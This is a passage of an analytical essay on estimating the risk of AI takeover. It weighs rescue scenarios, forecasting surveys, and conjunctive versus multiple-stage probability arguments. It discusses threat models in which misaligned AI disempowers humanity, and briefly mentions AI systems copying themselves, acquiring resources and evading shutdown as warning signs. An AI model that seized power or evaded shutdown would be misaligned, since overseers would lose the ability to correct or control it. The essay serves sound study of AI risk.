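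Alien scenarios can be judged partly by distance. Matolcsi reasons that the nearest aliens who spread through space are probably at least 100 million light years away, since closer ones would already have taken over the Earth. Aliens that far away can't yet know that humans exist, so they could neither send help nor attack in response to anything people do before 2050. Alien rescue or attack therefore matters only over much longer periods, or if aliens are already hiding nearby. There is no evidence that they are, or of what they would want. If an AI later sold copies of human minds to aliens, the buyers might be kind, or they might alter the copies to suit themselves.

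There is even less evidence about what simulators would do. Friendly simulators might rescue people from an AI, and indifferent ones might switch the simulation off. *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation* is a request to a simulator that values only paperclips to keep people running and make them cleverer, partly because they might notice the simulator's blind spots. If the world is a simulation, people can infer little from the fact that it is still running, because they could never observe that it had stopped. A simulator who wanted to know how AI takeovers turn out would have reason to let the AI finish, and perhaps no reason to continue the simulation afterwards.

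Divine intervention, too, could bring either rescue or disaster, since Cappelen and colleagues include both heaven and hell among their special survival stories. We can't conclude in any of these cases that rescue and disaster cancel out, because two outcomes with unknown probabilities needn't be equally likely.

### A morality that binds machines

Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician, suggests another rescue in *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*. There might be an objectively true morality that any sufficiently intelligent being could discover and would then have to obey. That would save humanity only if this morality favoured humans. It might instead require what he calls the hedonium apocalypse, in which the AI sacrifices people to turn matter into whatever produces the most pleasure.

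The rescue and apocalypse scenarios both require that a true morality exists, that a machine discovers it, and that the machine can't help obeying it. They differ only in what the morality demands. Someone who gives these three conditions a combined chance of 2% has to divide that 2% between the two scenarios. Most human moral codes forbid killing everyone, which is some reason to give rescue the larger share. But someone who believes that only the total amount of pleasure matters would have a case for giving it to the apocalypse.

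Häggström doesn't rely much on the possibility that alignment will prove easy. He is somewhat more hopeful about it than Yudkowsky and Soares are, but mainly because everyone may be confused about such a difficult question.

### Repeated luck

Humanity could also survive if powerful AI systems tried to destroy it but happened to fail every time. Cappelen and colleagues include this possibility, but expect that an attempt would eventually succeed. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of failing, humanity has a 35% chance of surviving ten attempts and a 4% chance of surviving thirty.

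The opposite of an unlikely rescue is an AI that should have been too weak to win but succeeds through one lucky break. Disaster has a clear advantage here because only one attempt has to succeed.

Still, luck may not have to last for thousands of years. Cappelen and colleagues think even a near-accident might lead to a ban. Luck would then have to last only until the ban took effect, perhaps through one or two attempts. Repeated failures might also have a common cause, such as the difficulty of making a working pathogen, which would make later failures more likely than the multiplication implies. Each failed attempt could still kill a great many people.

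### Success with little preparation

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2023 that humanity had a better than 10% chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries. He would therefore not consider this outcome unlikely, though someone confident that AI will take over would.

Karnofsky suggests that the first AI systems of roughly human ability might turn out safe because their training consisted mostly of imitating human writing, with only a little reward for getting results. Developers could add simple checks, such as heavy testing for bad behaviour and AI watchdogs trained to argue that other systems are dangerous. If safe systems then became common before dangerous ones did, they would outnumber the dangerous ones and could help people enforce safety standards. Karnofsky expects the effort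 to look like a mess, but says that many successful efforts do from close up, such as the eradication of smallpox.

Some of this is less convincing now, because developers have since started training AI for results on a large scale. Karnofsky guessed that they would do more of this, and thought it would make things worse. One reply to him was that good outcomes can't be the default, because people who introduce powerful technologies, such as social media, have rarely shown much foresight about their effects. Karnofsky considered most of the arguments for hopelessness plausible, but thought each was less than 50% likely to be right.

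The opposite scenario is catastrophe despite thorough preparation. A careful developer might test a system for years and miss one flaw, or build aligned AI that a small group then uses to seize power. Both sides of the debate over such scenarios can cite evidence, because people can observe how current systems behave and whether safety measures catch problems. They will be able to gather more of this evidence as systems improve, but they can't expect the same for scenarios involving simulators.

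### Surviving and keeping the future

Most of these rescues save people's lives without returning control to them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* regards this as a likely outcome if AI development continues on its present course. An AI with some regard for people could give them excellent lives with a small share of its resources, since a superintelligence would have better technology than any human government. But people would get only a tiny fraction of the roughly four billion galaxies within reach. They could never grow into anything comparable to the AIs in charge, and in the very distant future their small supply of matter and energy would run out.

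Cappelen and colleagues describe milder versions, in which AIs might run the world's governments and otherwise leave people to flourish, and harsher ones, in which AIs might confine people to something like a wildlife refuge. People might worship the AIs and not find their lives unpleasant. Some might also escape to Mars or to spaceships that are always fleeing, but the human population could stay so small for thousands of years that Cappelen and colleagues wouldn't call it survival.

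The table shows what each rescue would deliver if it worked.

| Rescue | What people would have | Prevents extinction? | Prevents existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cares slightly | Life on a sliver of resources, without power | Yes | No, if permanent |
| AI fears it is in a simulation | Freedom on Earth, and little or nothing beyond it | Yes | Probably not |
| AI sells people to aliens | Life as copies, on the aliens' terms | Disputed | No |
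| AI obeys a true morality | Whatever that morality grants them | Yes | Depends on the morality |
| God, aliens or simulators step in | Perhaps life as before, under a stronger power | Yes | Perhaps |
| Attacks keep failing | Life as before, until the next attempt | While luck lasts | While luck lasts |
| Success with little preparation | Continued control | Yes | Yes |

The best-developed arguments are that an AI might care slightly about humans and those based on simulations. Both could greatly reduce an estimate of the risk of extinction while hardly changing an estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe. Greenblatt and Soares disagree sharply about how many people would die, but they agree that an AI takeover would leave people powerless. Soares says humanity would at best end up as something like zoo animals.

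People also disagree about how much the loss would matter. For someone who wants the universe to contain as much happiness as possible, keeping one planet out of billions of galaxies is almost a total loss. Matolcsi has some sympathy with this view but also wants friends and their children to live, and the simulation plan serves that second wish.

### The poison comparison

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss unlikely rescues more generally in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another of the online resources for their book. They compare the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. The friend might reach a hospital where a brilliant doctor invents a miracle cure that leaves them alive but paralysed from the neck down. That slim chance of surviving paralysed is no reason to drink the poison. They conclude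 that niche scenarios shouldn't distract from the most likely outcome, in which AI consumes the Earth for its resources and kills everyone.

This combines a claim about attention with a claim about probability, that AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone than to keep anyone alive. The comparison to poison can't support the claim about probability, because people know how deadly a poison is from earlier victims, and there have been no earlier AI takeovers. Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for that claim is that very few of the goals an AI could have involve caring about people in the right way. This is a good argument against expecting a flourishing future, but a weaker one against expecting bare survival, which requires much less to go right. Greenblatt directly disagrees with them about survival, and puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at 25%.

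The claim about attention could be right even if the claim about probability is wrong. If the rescued people would be permanent captives, leaving out rescue scenarios barely changes an estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe, and a takeover would still be worth preventing. But an estimate of the risk of extinction has to include these scenarios, because by Greenblatt's figures some people survive in three out of four takeovers.

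Matolcsi makes a similar complaint. Yudkowsky and Soares are known for telling people that AI will kill their children with more than 90% probability, which is a claim about deaths. Matolcsi argues that if their real concern is the loss of the galaxies, they should say so. Soares told Greenblatt that he was happy to acknowledge the caveat, but that the chance of an AI selling copies of people to aliens was too exotic to mention when explaining the basic danger.

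## Putting numbers on very small probabilities

People are used to probabilities the size of Greenblatt's 25%. Many scenarios on either list need far smaller ones, and most people have little feel for the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Across a list of thirty scenarios, that difference can determine the overall risk estimate.

People learn little from personal experience about how unlikely a rare disaster is. If a disaster has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, someone who lives for 80 years has a 45% chance of never seeing it. At 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of never seeing it is 99%. Never having seen the disaster is therefore only weak evidence about which figure is right.

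The usual answer scales don't help much with very small probabilities. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes medical experts who disliked marking probabilities on a line from 0 to 1 because it gave them so little to go by. On a ten-centimetre line, 1 in 100 is a millimetre from zero and 1 in 10,000 is a hundredth of a millimetre from it. The researchers then asked the experts to picture a hundred patients with a particular kind of cancer, but the experts found this hard or impossible because the cancer was so rare.

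Asking about an unlikely event can make it seem more likely. Morris (2023) writes in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero, but give it too much weight once they have to think about it. An estimator who considers a list of disasters but no rescues may therefore overestimate the probability of the disasters and treat the probability of a rescue as zero.

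### Percentages and odds

The form of a question can greatly change the answer. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute describes an experiment on members of the public. The institute recruited 912 college graduates online and asked them to give the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. It then asked the same people again, but showed them ten events for comparison, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time they had to answer by filling in the X in "1 in X".

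| Median answer for extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As odds, with comparison events |
|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The second answer for AI is 600,000 times smaller than the first. Taken literally, it means that extinction by AI is a hundred times less likely than a given person being killed by lightning.

The institute changed two things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from the odds and how much from the examples. The examples clearly mattered, because when the institute later removed the rarest ones, several people chose the lowest number left. Karger says they may have been badly calibrated, or may just have wanted to say that the risk was very low. Neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million is a reliable estimate of what the public believes.

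AI's share of the total risk barely changed, at 40% in the first set of medians and 50% in the second. This is weak evidence that people may be better at comparing two small risks than at putting a number on either, because medians from separate questions need not be consistent with each other.

When Karger gave the interview in September 2024, the institute hadn't tried the experiment on experts or on superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events a year or two ahead. Both groups probably have firmer views and more practice with probabilities. But even if their estimates fell by a factor only a thousandth as large, 600, an estimate of 3% would drop to 1 in 20,000.

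Researchers can at least test which way of asking for a very small probability works best when the answer is known. Death rates from lightning, bee stings and falling fridges are on record, so researchers can ask about them in several ways and compare the errors. Karger says early results from a few hundred people showed that some ways of asking gave more accurate answers than others.

### Experts against superforecasters

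The institute ran its first public survey alongside the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts spent June to October 2022 making forecasts and trying to persuade each other. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' forecasts ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

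The experts started at 6% and the superforecasters at 0.5%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' figure was still eight times the superforecasters'. Karger recalls exchanges in which an expert cited Toby Ord's book and a superforecaster answered that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence.

*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that between five and eight superforecasters gave a probability of zero on each of four extinction questions. Zero is a much stronger claim than one in a billion, because no later evidence can raise it.

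When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. AI systems had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so, which is some reason to trust the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk less. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy had no clear relation to how worried they were about the long term.

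In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk from AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the sceptics 0.12%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and hardly converged. But for a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of their disagreement seems to have been about when AI would become dangerous.

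### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel several times a year. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians for slow and rapid AI progress. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their overall medians for 2030 and 2050, and the Greek site Insider.gr, drawing on Bloomberg, has the remaining figures.

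| Catastrophe by | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts, if progress is slow | Experts, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 2% | 0.88% | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 5% | 2.4% | 2% | 10% |

The institute summarizes the effect of rapid progress as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That matches the figures for 2050 and 2100, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold. Each of the experts' overall figures lies between their figures for slow and rapid progress, as basic consistency requires.

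*How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports that the 2022 median estimates for the same outcome by 2100 were 12% among experts and 2% among superforecasters. The experts' median has since more than halved, while the superforecasters' has risen slightly. The two surveys had different participants, so this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

Superforecasters gave a 70% chance to an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% from experts and 35% from the public. They gave a lower probability than experts only for the far larger disaster.

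None of these figures is an estimate of existential risk, because humanity could recover from such a disaster, and a permanent takeover could happen with few deaths. *The Probability Conflation* (2023) makes a related objection to yes-or-no questions about extreme events. A small error in the probability of a rare event can accompany a huge error in its size, so a good forecast of whether deaths will pass 10% gives little information about how far past 10% they would go.

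A looser definition of catastrophe produces much higher numbers. In late 2025, MIT researchers surveyed 272 experts, using a definition that included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause such a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The other panel's 0.3% estimate covers the same years, but the two results are not directly comparable because that estimate is for the deaths of 800 million people, while a large financial loss alone would meet the MIT definition.

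### Can anything support these numbers?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters can't justify a probability of extinction from AI to a sceptic. Forecasters can usually justify a probability by counting past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, or by calculating it from a theory, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither method works here. People have tried counting animal extinctions and comparing AI to the industrial revolution, but these provide no evidence about whether someone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

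Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but scientists have recorded thousands of small ones and know how frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate. No such relationship is known for AI, where the unknowns concern technology and politics, so estimates rest on personal judgement. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay reissued under that title in 2026, says that the newer estimates are no more rigorous than the earlier ones.

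*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) notes that forecasters have shown their skill on events with probabilities between roughly 5% and 95%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on such events can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates much smaller risks. They imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answer different sets of ordinary questions, showing reliably which is better would take about a trillion forecasts under one common scoring rule.

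Most of that trillion comes from the choice of questions. About a thousand questions would be enough if both forecasters answered the same ones and all of them concerned events with probabilities below 1%. A simpler check is to count how many of the events happen. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and 1% is right, there is only a 5% chance that none of them happens. Researchers can therefore identify people who exaggerate small risks in general, but they can't show that someone who is good at judging the risk from falling fridges is also good at judging the risk from AI. The essay's argument still holds on that point.

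Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons why the estimates might be too high. One is that people who fear AI are more likely to study its risks. A comment on Morris's post quotes some evidence for this: about 42% of the tournament's experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, who take existential risk very seriously, but only 9% of its superforecasters had. Another is that some scoring rules set no limit on the penalty for giving zero probability to something that happens, which makes it rational to answer near the top of one's range. This reason is weaker, because someone who finds 1% and one in a million equally believable should answer about 0.5%, which is near the top of the range but isn't an exaggeration.

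### Two frameworks, the same evidence

According to a more mathematical argument from 2026, even an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would have no stable probability to report. A probability is stable here if all reasonable scientific frameworks give similar figures in light of the evidence. The probability of an asteroid impact is stable because new observations move every reasonable model of asteroid orbits towards the same answer. With AI, people disagree about the mechanism itself. Bostrom has compared building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who would otherwise die, and Yudkowsky replied with a mocking parable about an asteroid.

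By Bayes' rule, the odds between two frameworks after some evidence are

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how much more strongly one framework predicted the evidence than the other did. If both predicted the history of AI so far equally well, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay where they were. Suppose one framework implies a 60% risk and the other 2%. Someone who gives them equal weight arrives at 31%, and someone who gives the first only a tenth of the weight arrives at 7.8%. Another uneventful year won't bring these two people any closer. Some news could even drive them apart, if an AI that finds many software flaws looks like a growing threat to one and a useful defence to the other.

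One objection is that astronomers on a planet with no history of impacts could still work out what a moon-sized object would do to it. The answer is that they would agree on the physics, whereas people disagree about the equivalent facts for AI takeover. That is fair, but it doesn't mean all future evidence will be neutral. In the 2023 collaboration, both groups said they would become more worried if an independent evaluator found that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The sceptics gave this a 1% chance of happening by 2030, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. The 2026 argument includes a recommendation to look for early signs like this, whose meaning both sides agree on beforehand.

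### What rough numbers can do

Both criticisms are good reasons not to treat 2% or 10% as a measurement, but weaker reasons to stop using numbers altogether, since people who only call a risk "small" may mean very different things. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US competition regulator, who described herself as an optimist about extinction from AI and then put the chance at about 15%.

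Numbers also let us check whether someone's beliefs are consistent. A person who gives a 1% chance to an AI catastrophe from any cause and a 2% chance to an AI catastrophe involving an engineered virus has made a mistake, whatever the true risk is. Repeating a survey with the same people can show whether they change their views in response to events, much as economists have tracked professional forecasts of inflation since the 1960s. Narayanan accepts this use of forecasting and advises the institute's panel.

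Relative probabilities are often the most useful figures for a list of unlikely scenarios. If an estimator is sure that one scenario is at least ten times more likely than another, that judgement can guide further research even if both probability estimates are wrong by a factor of a hundred.

### Nobody has asked about rescues

No survey seems to have asked people for probabilities of rescue scenarios, as these surveys did for disasters. The MIT researchers came closest when they asked their experts to suppose that people had taken cost-effective precautions. Their estimates for all 24 risks fell, although five stayed above 10%. But precautions are planned in advance, and the question doesn't cover a takeover that fails or a misaligned AI that spares people. The institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds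 by 2030, but such a restriction could be much weaker than a ban that saves humanity. The institute planned to ask next about the benefits of AI, but benefits such as a cure for cancer wouldn't prevent a takeover.

The disaster figures probably already include some rescues. Several of the institute's forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before any disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. A reader of Hanania's article similarly suggested that optimistic forecasts in general may assume governments will ban or seriously restrict the technology. Someone who starts with a survey's 2% and then reduces it by a fifth for the chance of a ban may therefore be counting the ban twice. Most of the people surveyed probably didn't think of stranger rescues, such as an AI that fears it is in a simulation, but we can't tell from a single total which rescues it includes.

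### A procedure for small probabilities

An estimator can avoid the worst of these problems by asking about disasters and rescues in the same way:

1. Write down the outcome, the period and anything the question takes for granted. For example: "If a misaligned AI takes over before 2050, how likely are people to win back control by 2100?"
2. Compare the scenario with events of known probability, from common to very rare. A fair die shows a six 1 time in 6, ten coin tosses all land heads about 1 time in 1,000, and twenty do so about 1 time in a million. Decide only whether the scenario is more or less likely than each. On another day, repeat this without the rarest events, and if the answer changes, use a range that covers both answers.
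3. Write the result as a percentage and as odds, with the same second number throughout, such as 50 in 10,000 and 2 in 10,000. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people can mistake 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500, because 700 is the bigger number.
4. Keep the range. If a calculation needs a single figure, average the probabilities themselves. For a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, with both ends equally believable, that gives about 0.5%. The halfway point in powers of ten is 0.1%, which is five times too low.
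5. Ask the question in reverse. The chance that the scenario happens and the chance that it doesn't, estimated separately, should add up to 100%. Then put the mirror scenario through the same steps, with the same comparison events.

Suppose an estimator says an unforeseen disaster would strike in 1 in 200 of the futures that look safe, and an unforeseen rescue would come in 1 in 100,000 of the futures that look doomed. She is treating the rescue as 500 times less likely than the disaster. She may have a good reason, for instance that a powerful AI would work hard to prevent any rescue. If she can't think of a reason strong enough to justify a factor of 500, she should judge both scenarios against the comparison events again.

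## Combining steps without forcing the answer

Estimators usually combine the probabilities of a scenario's steps by multiplying them. If ten steps each have an 80% chance, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Catastrophe is therefore unlikely if the ten steps lead to it, but has an 89% chance if they are ten things that must go right for humanity to survive. Someone who feels about 80% sure of most things can reach either answer, depending on which outcome they break into steps.

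*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a model of a disaster conjunctive if several conditions must all hold, and disjunctive if any one of several is enough. Real disasters often mix the two. A house might burn down because of a gas leak and a spark together, or because of lightning alone. If the yearly chances of the leak, the spark and the lightning are 10%, 20% and 1%, and they are independent, the risk is about 3%. Leaving out the lightning would lower the estimate to 2%.

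### Six premises for catastrophe

Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) contains the best-known conjunctive estimate. In an April 2021 draft, he put the chance that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. A year later he had raised it to more than 10%. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people.

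In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares (2021) gave his own quick figures for the same premises, each conditional on the earlier ones being true.

| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 100% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
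| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Most of the gap comes from two rows: how difficult alignment is, and whether damage grows into a permanent loss of power. If Carlsmith used Soares's figures for only those two, his 5% would become 27%.

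But Soares also objected to the form of the argument. People who want to look reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a probability of about 50%. At 50% each, six steps multiply to 1.6% and three to 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the number of steps. His own answers showed a smaller version of the same effect. He got 77% from a three-premise version of the argument and 69% from the six premises, even though he knew about the problem and expected it to lower the six-premise figure.

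Carlsmith's report also has a version phrased in terms of survival, but in that version humanity survives if any one of the six premises fails. If each premise has a 50% chance of failing, the chance of survival is 98.4%, which is the same calculation expressed as the probability of survival instead of catastrophe. Soares thinks a proper test has to assume that survival requires many things to go right. As an illustration, he supposed that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent, safety-minded research culture (60%). Together these give a 22.5% chance of survival.

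Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if some of the three were missing. For instance, a mediocre research community could still solve an easy problem. This possibility greatly affects the result. If humanity also survived in 40% of the futures where at least one was missing, its overall chance of survival would be 53.5%.

He also argued that some claims do require many things to happen. The chance that lightning strikes you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, should come out tiny. The skill lies in dividing an argument where it naturally divides, though there is some freedom in how to do it. For example, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument with separate claims that AI systems will develop goals that conflict with ours and that they will seek power to achieve them.

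It is therefore more useful to argue about whether each step is necessary than about how many steps there are. Carlsmith's premises do fairly well by this standard. He could think of catastrophes that would bypass one of them, such as someone building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, but he doubted that these made up close to half of the risk. Even if they made up half, his original estimate would only double, from 5% to 10%.

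### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, and put his chance at about 2%. Trump won the nomination, and Yudkowsky later used the forecast as an example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's account of the three mistakes behind the fallacy.

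One mistake is failing to update after each stage. Suppose ten light bulbs come from the same batch, and there is a 50% chance that they all work and a 50% chance that none do. If the first bulb lights up, the rest will too, so the chance that all ten light up is 50%. Someone who gave each bulb a separate 50% chance would get 1 in 1,024. Similarly, a candidate who has won the early contests is probably stronger than the forecaster thought. Yudkowsky adds that people update too little when they only imagine an early success, and would update more if they saw it happen.

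Another mistake is ignoring alternative routes, as in the lightning example. The last is avoiding extreme probabilities. Suppose an outcome is really 90% likely and someone describes it as 24 steps. Each step then needs an average probability of about 99.6%. Few people would give a figure that high 24 times, and if they gave 95% instead, the combined probability would be 29%. A sceptic who wants a low answer can therefore get one by listing more steps.

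Kaufman wrote his post because Yudkowsky had used one of his estimates about cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, as an especially bad example. Kaufman replied that each of his figures did assume that the earlier steps had succeeded, and that he knew of only one serious route to revival. He conceded that his first version had so many miscellaneous categories that failure for "other reasons" alone came to 75%. But he defended the method, pointing out that businesses use it successfully to predict how many people will get through each step towards a purchase. The comparison is limited because businesses can count how many people get through each step, and nobody can do that for AI takeover.

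The multiplication rule holds however strongly the steps depend on each other, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A critic who accuses an estimate of the "multiple-stage fallacy" therefore still has to show that one of the probabilities is wrong, or that the outcome can happen without one of the steps.

The same mistakes can make catastrophe look too likely. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, imagines someone who says that humanity must survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. If a 99% chance of survival feels reasonable for each year, the chance of doom over the century comes to 63%. Harms calls this nonsense, because nobody has grounds for choosing 99% for 2093 in particular.

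Cappelen and colleagues' 63% chance that oversight fails within a thousand years comes from the same kind of calculation, and is correct if the yearly risk is 0.1%. If the estimator instead thinks yearly risks of 0.19% and 0.01% are equally likely, the average is still 0.1%, but the chance of failure over the thousand years falls to 47%, because each safe century makes the lower figure more likely.

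### Five stages to 2.6%

In a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. He lists five things that could prevent this, much as the survival-story calculation does, and assumes at each stage that the earlier ones have failed.

| What might prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Futures still headed for catastrophe |
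|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent AI agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods | 70% | 8.1% |
| An alarming near miss leads people to shut AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. He had explicitly assumed that the AI got past all the earlier stages, and he thought it could still easily fail at the last one. That made his case unlike Trump's, where winning the first few stages made the rest likely. He also pointed out that people often make the opposite mistake and forget to multiply the probabilities at all.

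Harms, in a rebuttal, accuses him of all three mistakes that Yudkowsky describes. Harms's most convincing argument concerns the two alignment stages. Some of the reasons for hoping that better methods will work, such as shaping an AI's drives by reward and training it in many environments, are also reasons to expect ordinary training to work. But the later stage applies only to futures where ordinary training has failed, so those reasons should count for much less at that stage. If better methods had a 35% chance of working instead of 70%, his overall risk estimate would rise from 2.6% to 5.6%.

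Harms at first took "ordinary training" to mean only training on human ratings of the AI's answers. He later accepted that Bentham's Bulldog probably meant current alignment methods in general, and that much of his own criticism of that stage might fail. But the wider meaning makes the double counting worse, because it leaves fewer untried methods for the next stage.

For the near miss, Harms lists five things that have to happen: the AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. He then quotes Bentham's Bulldog's remark that five steps at 80% come to about one in three. This would raise the total to 4.4%. But Harms is himself breaking an outcome he finds unlikely into many steps and giving each a middling number. If an AI did something terrible enough to unite the world against it, people would also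 be more likely to keep a ban in place. The argument that 60% is too high needs better support than this multiplication.

The evidence about how people react to disasters is mixed. Bentham's Bulldog cites the nuclear shutdowns that followed Chernobyl, but Harms answers that most of the world kept its reactors and that countries are still building them. Soares had made a similar argument when he told Carlsmith that Covid cost trillions of dollars but did not end risky research on viruses. Carlsmith thought that an AI that killed 50 million people would be different, and could lead to bans and even to threats of war against countries that broke them. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but considered it very unlikely, since few AIs would be strong enough to do that much damage but too weak to kill everyone.

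The estimate for the final stage should also reflect that, by then, people have already failed to notice the danger or failed to act on it. This weakens Bentham's Bulldog's suggestion that an AI might be unable to develop the weapons it needs without conducting experiments that people would notice. If updating on those failures lowers the chance that the AI is too weak from 20% to 5%, and the other two changes also stand, the three moderate corrections raise the total estimate from 2.6% to 11%.

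Harms also names routes that the five stages leave out. People might misuse an aligned AI, lose power gradually to automated competitors, or fall victim to a single rogue system in a world where most systems are aligned. Bentham's Bulldog estimates about an 8% chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in ways other than misalignment. His total estimate for existential catastrophe from AI is therefore around 10%, and the 2.6% figure covers only misalignment.

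Harms would replace the five stages with two: people might not build superintelligence, and if they do, it might turn out fine. This removes the double counting, but the number of stages still affects the estimate. Someone who thinks superintelligence is 90% likely and has no idea what happens next might answer 50% to the second question, which gives a 45% risk of a bad outcome. People's reluctance to give extreme numbers pushes the estimated risk towards very low values when there is a long list of safeguards, and towards high values when there are only two stages.

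### Does uncertainty lower the risk?

The 2022 essay "Dissolving AI Risk" estimates the risk at 1.6%, mainly by using a range of probabilities for each step. Its author, a health economist, surveyed 42 readers of online forums about a version of Carlsmith's premises that assumes advanced AI is invented. Multiplying an average answer for each premise gave 18.7%. But answers to the same question often differed widely, and the author argued that an average conceals this.

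The method comes from a 2018 paper on aliens by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. The blogger Scott Alexander explained their idea by imagining that God tosses a coin to decide whether to create ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to find no aliens. To apply this to AI, the author had a computer choose one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. The author concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

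Low results are common because one very low answer makes the whole product low, and no high answer can make up for it, since even multiplying by 100% leaves the product unchanged. This arithmetic doesn't show that the risk is lower than people thought.

Suppose a catastrophe needs two independent steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. There are four equally likely cases, with risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The median, or middle value, is 9%, and three of the four cases are well below 25%. Now imagine 400 planets, a hundred for each case. On average, 1 + 9 + 9 + 81 = 100 of them suffer the catastrophe, which is 25%. That is also what the estimator would get by giving each step its average probability of 50%. In general, if the uncertainties about two steps are independent,

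mean of (p₁ × p₂) = (mean of p₁) × (mean of p₂)

and the same is true for any number of steps. Spreading out the uncertainty around the same means lowers the median and leaves the expected risk unchanged. Someone who has to state a single probability of catastrophe, or bet on it, should use the expected risk.

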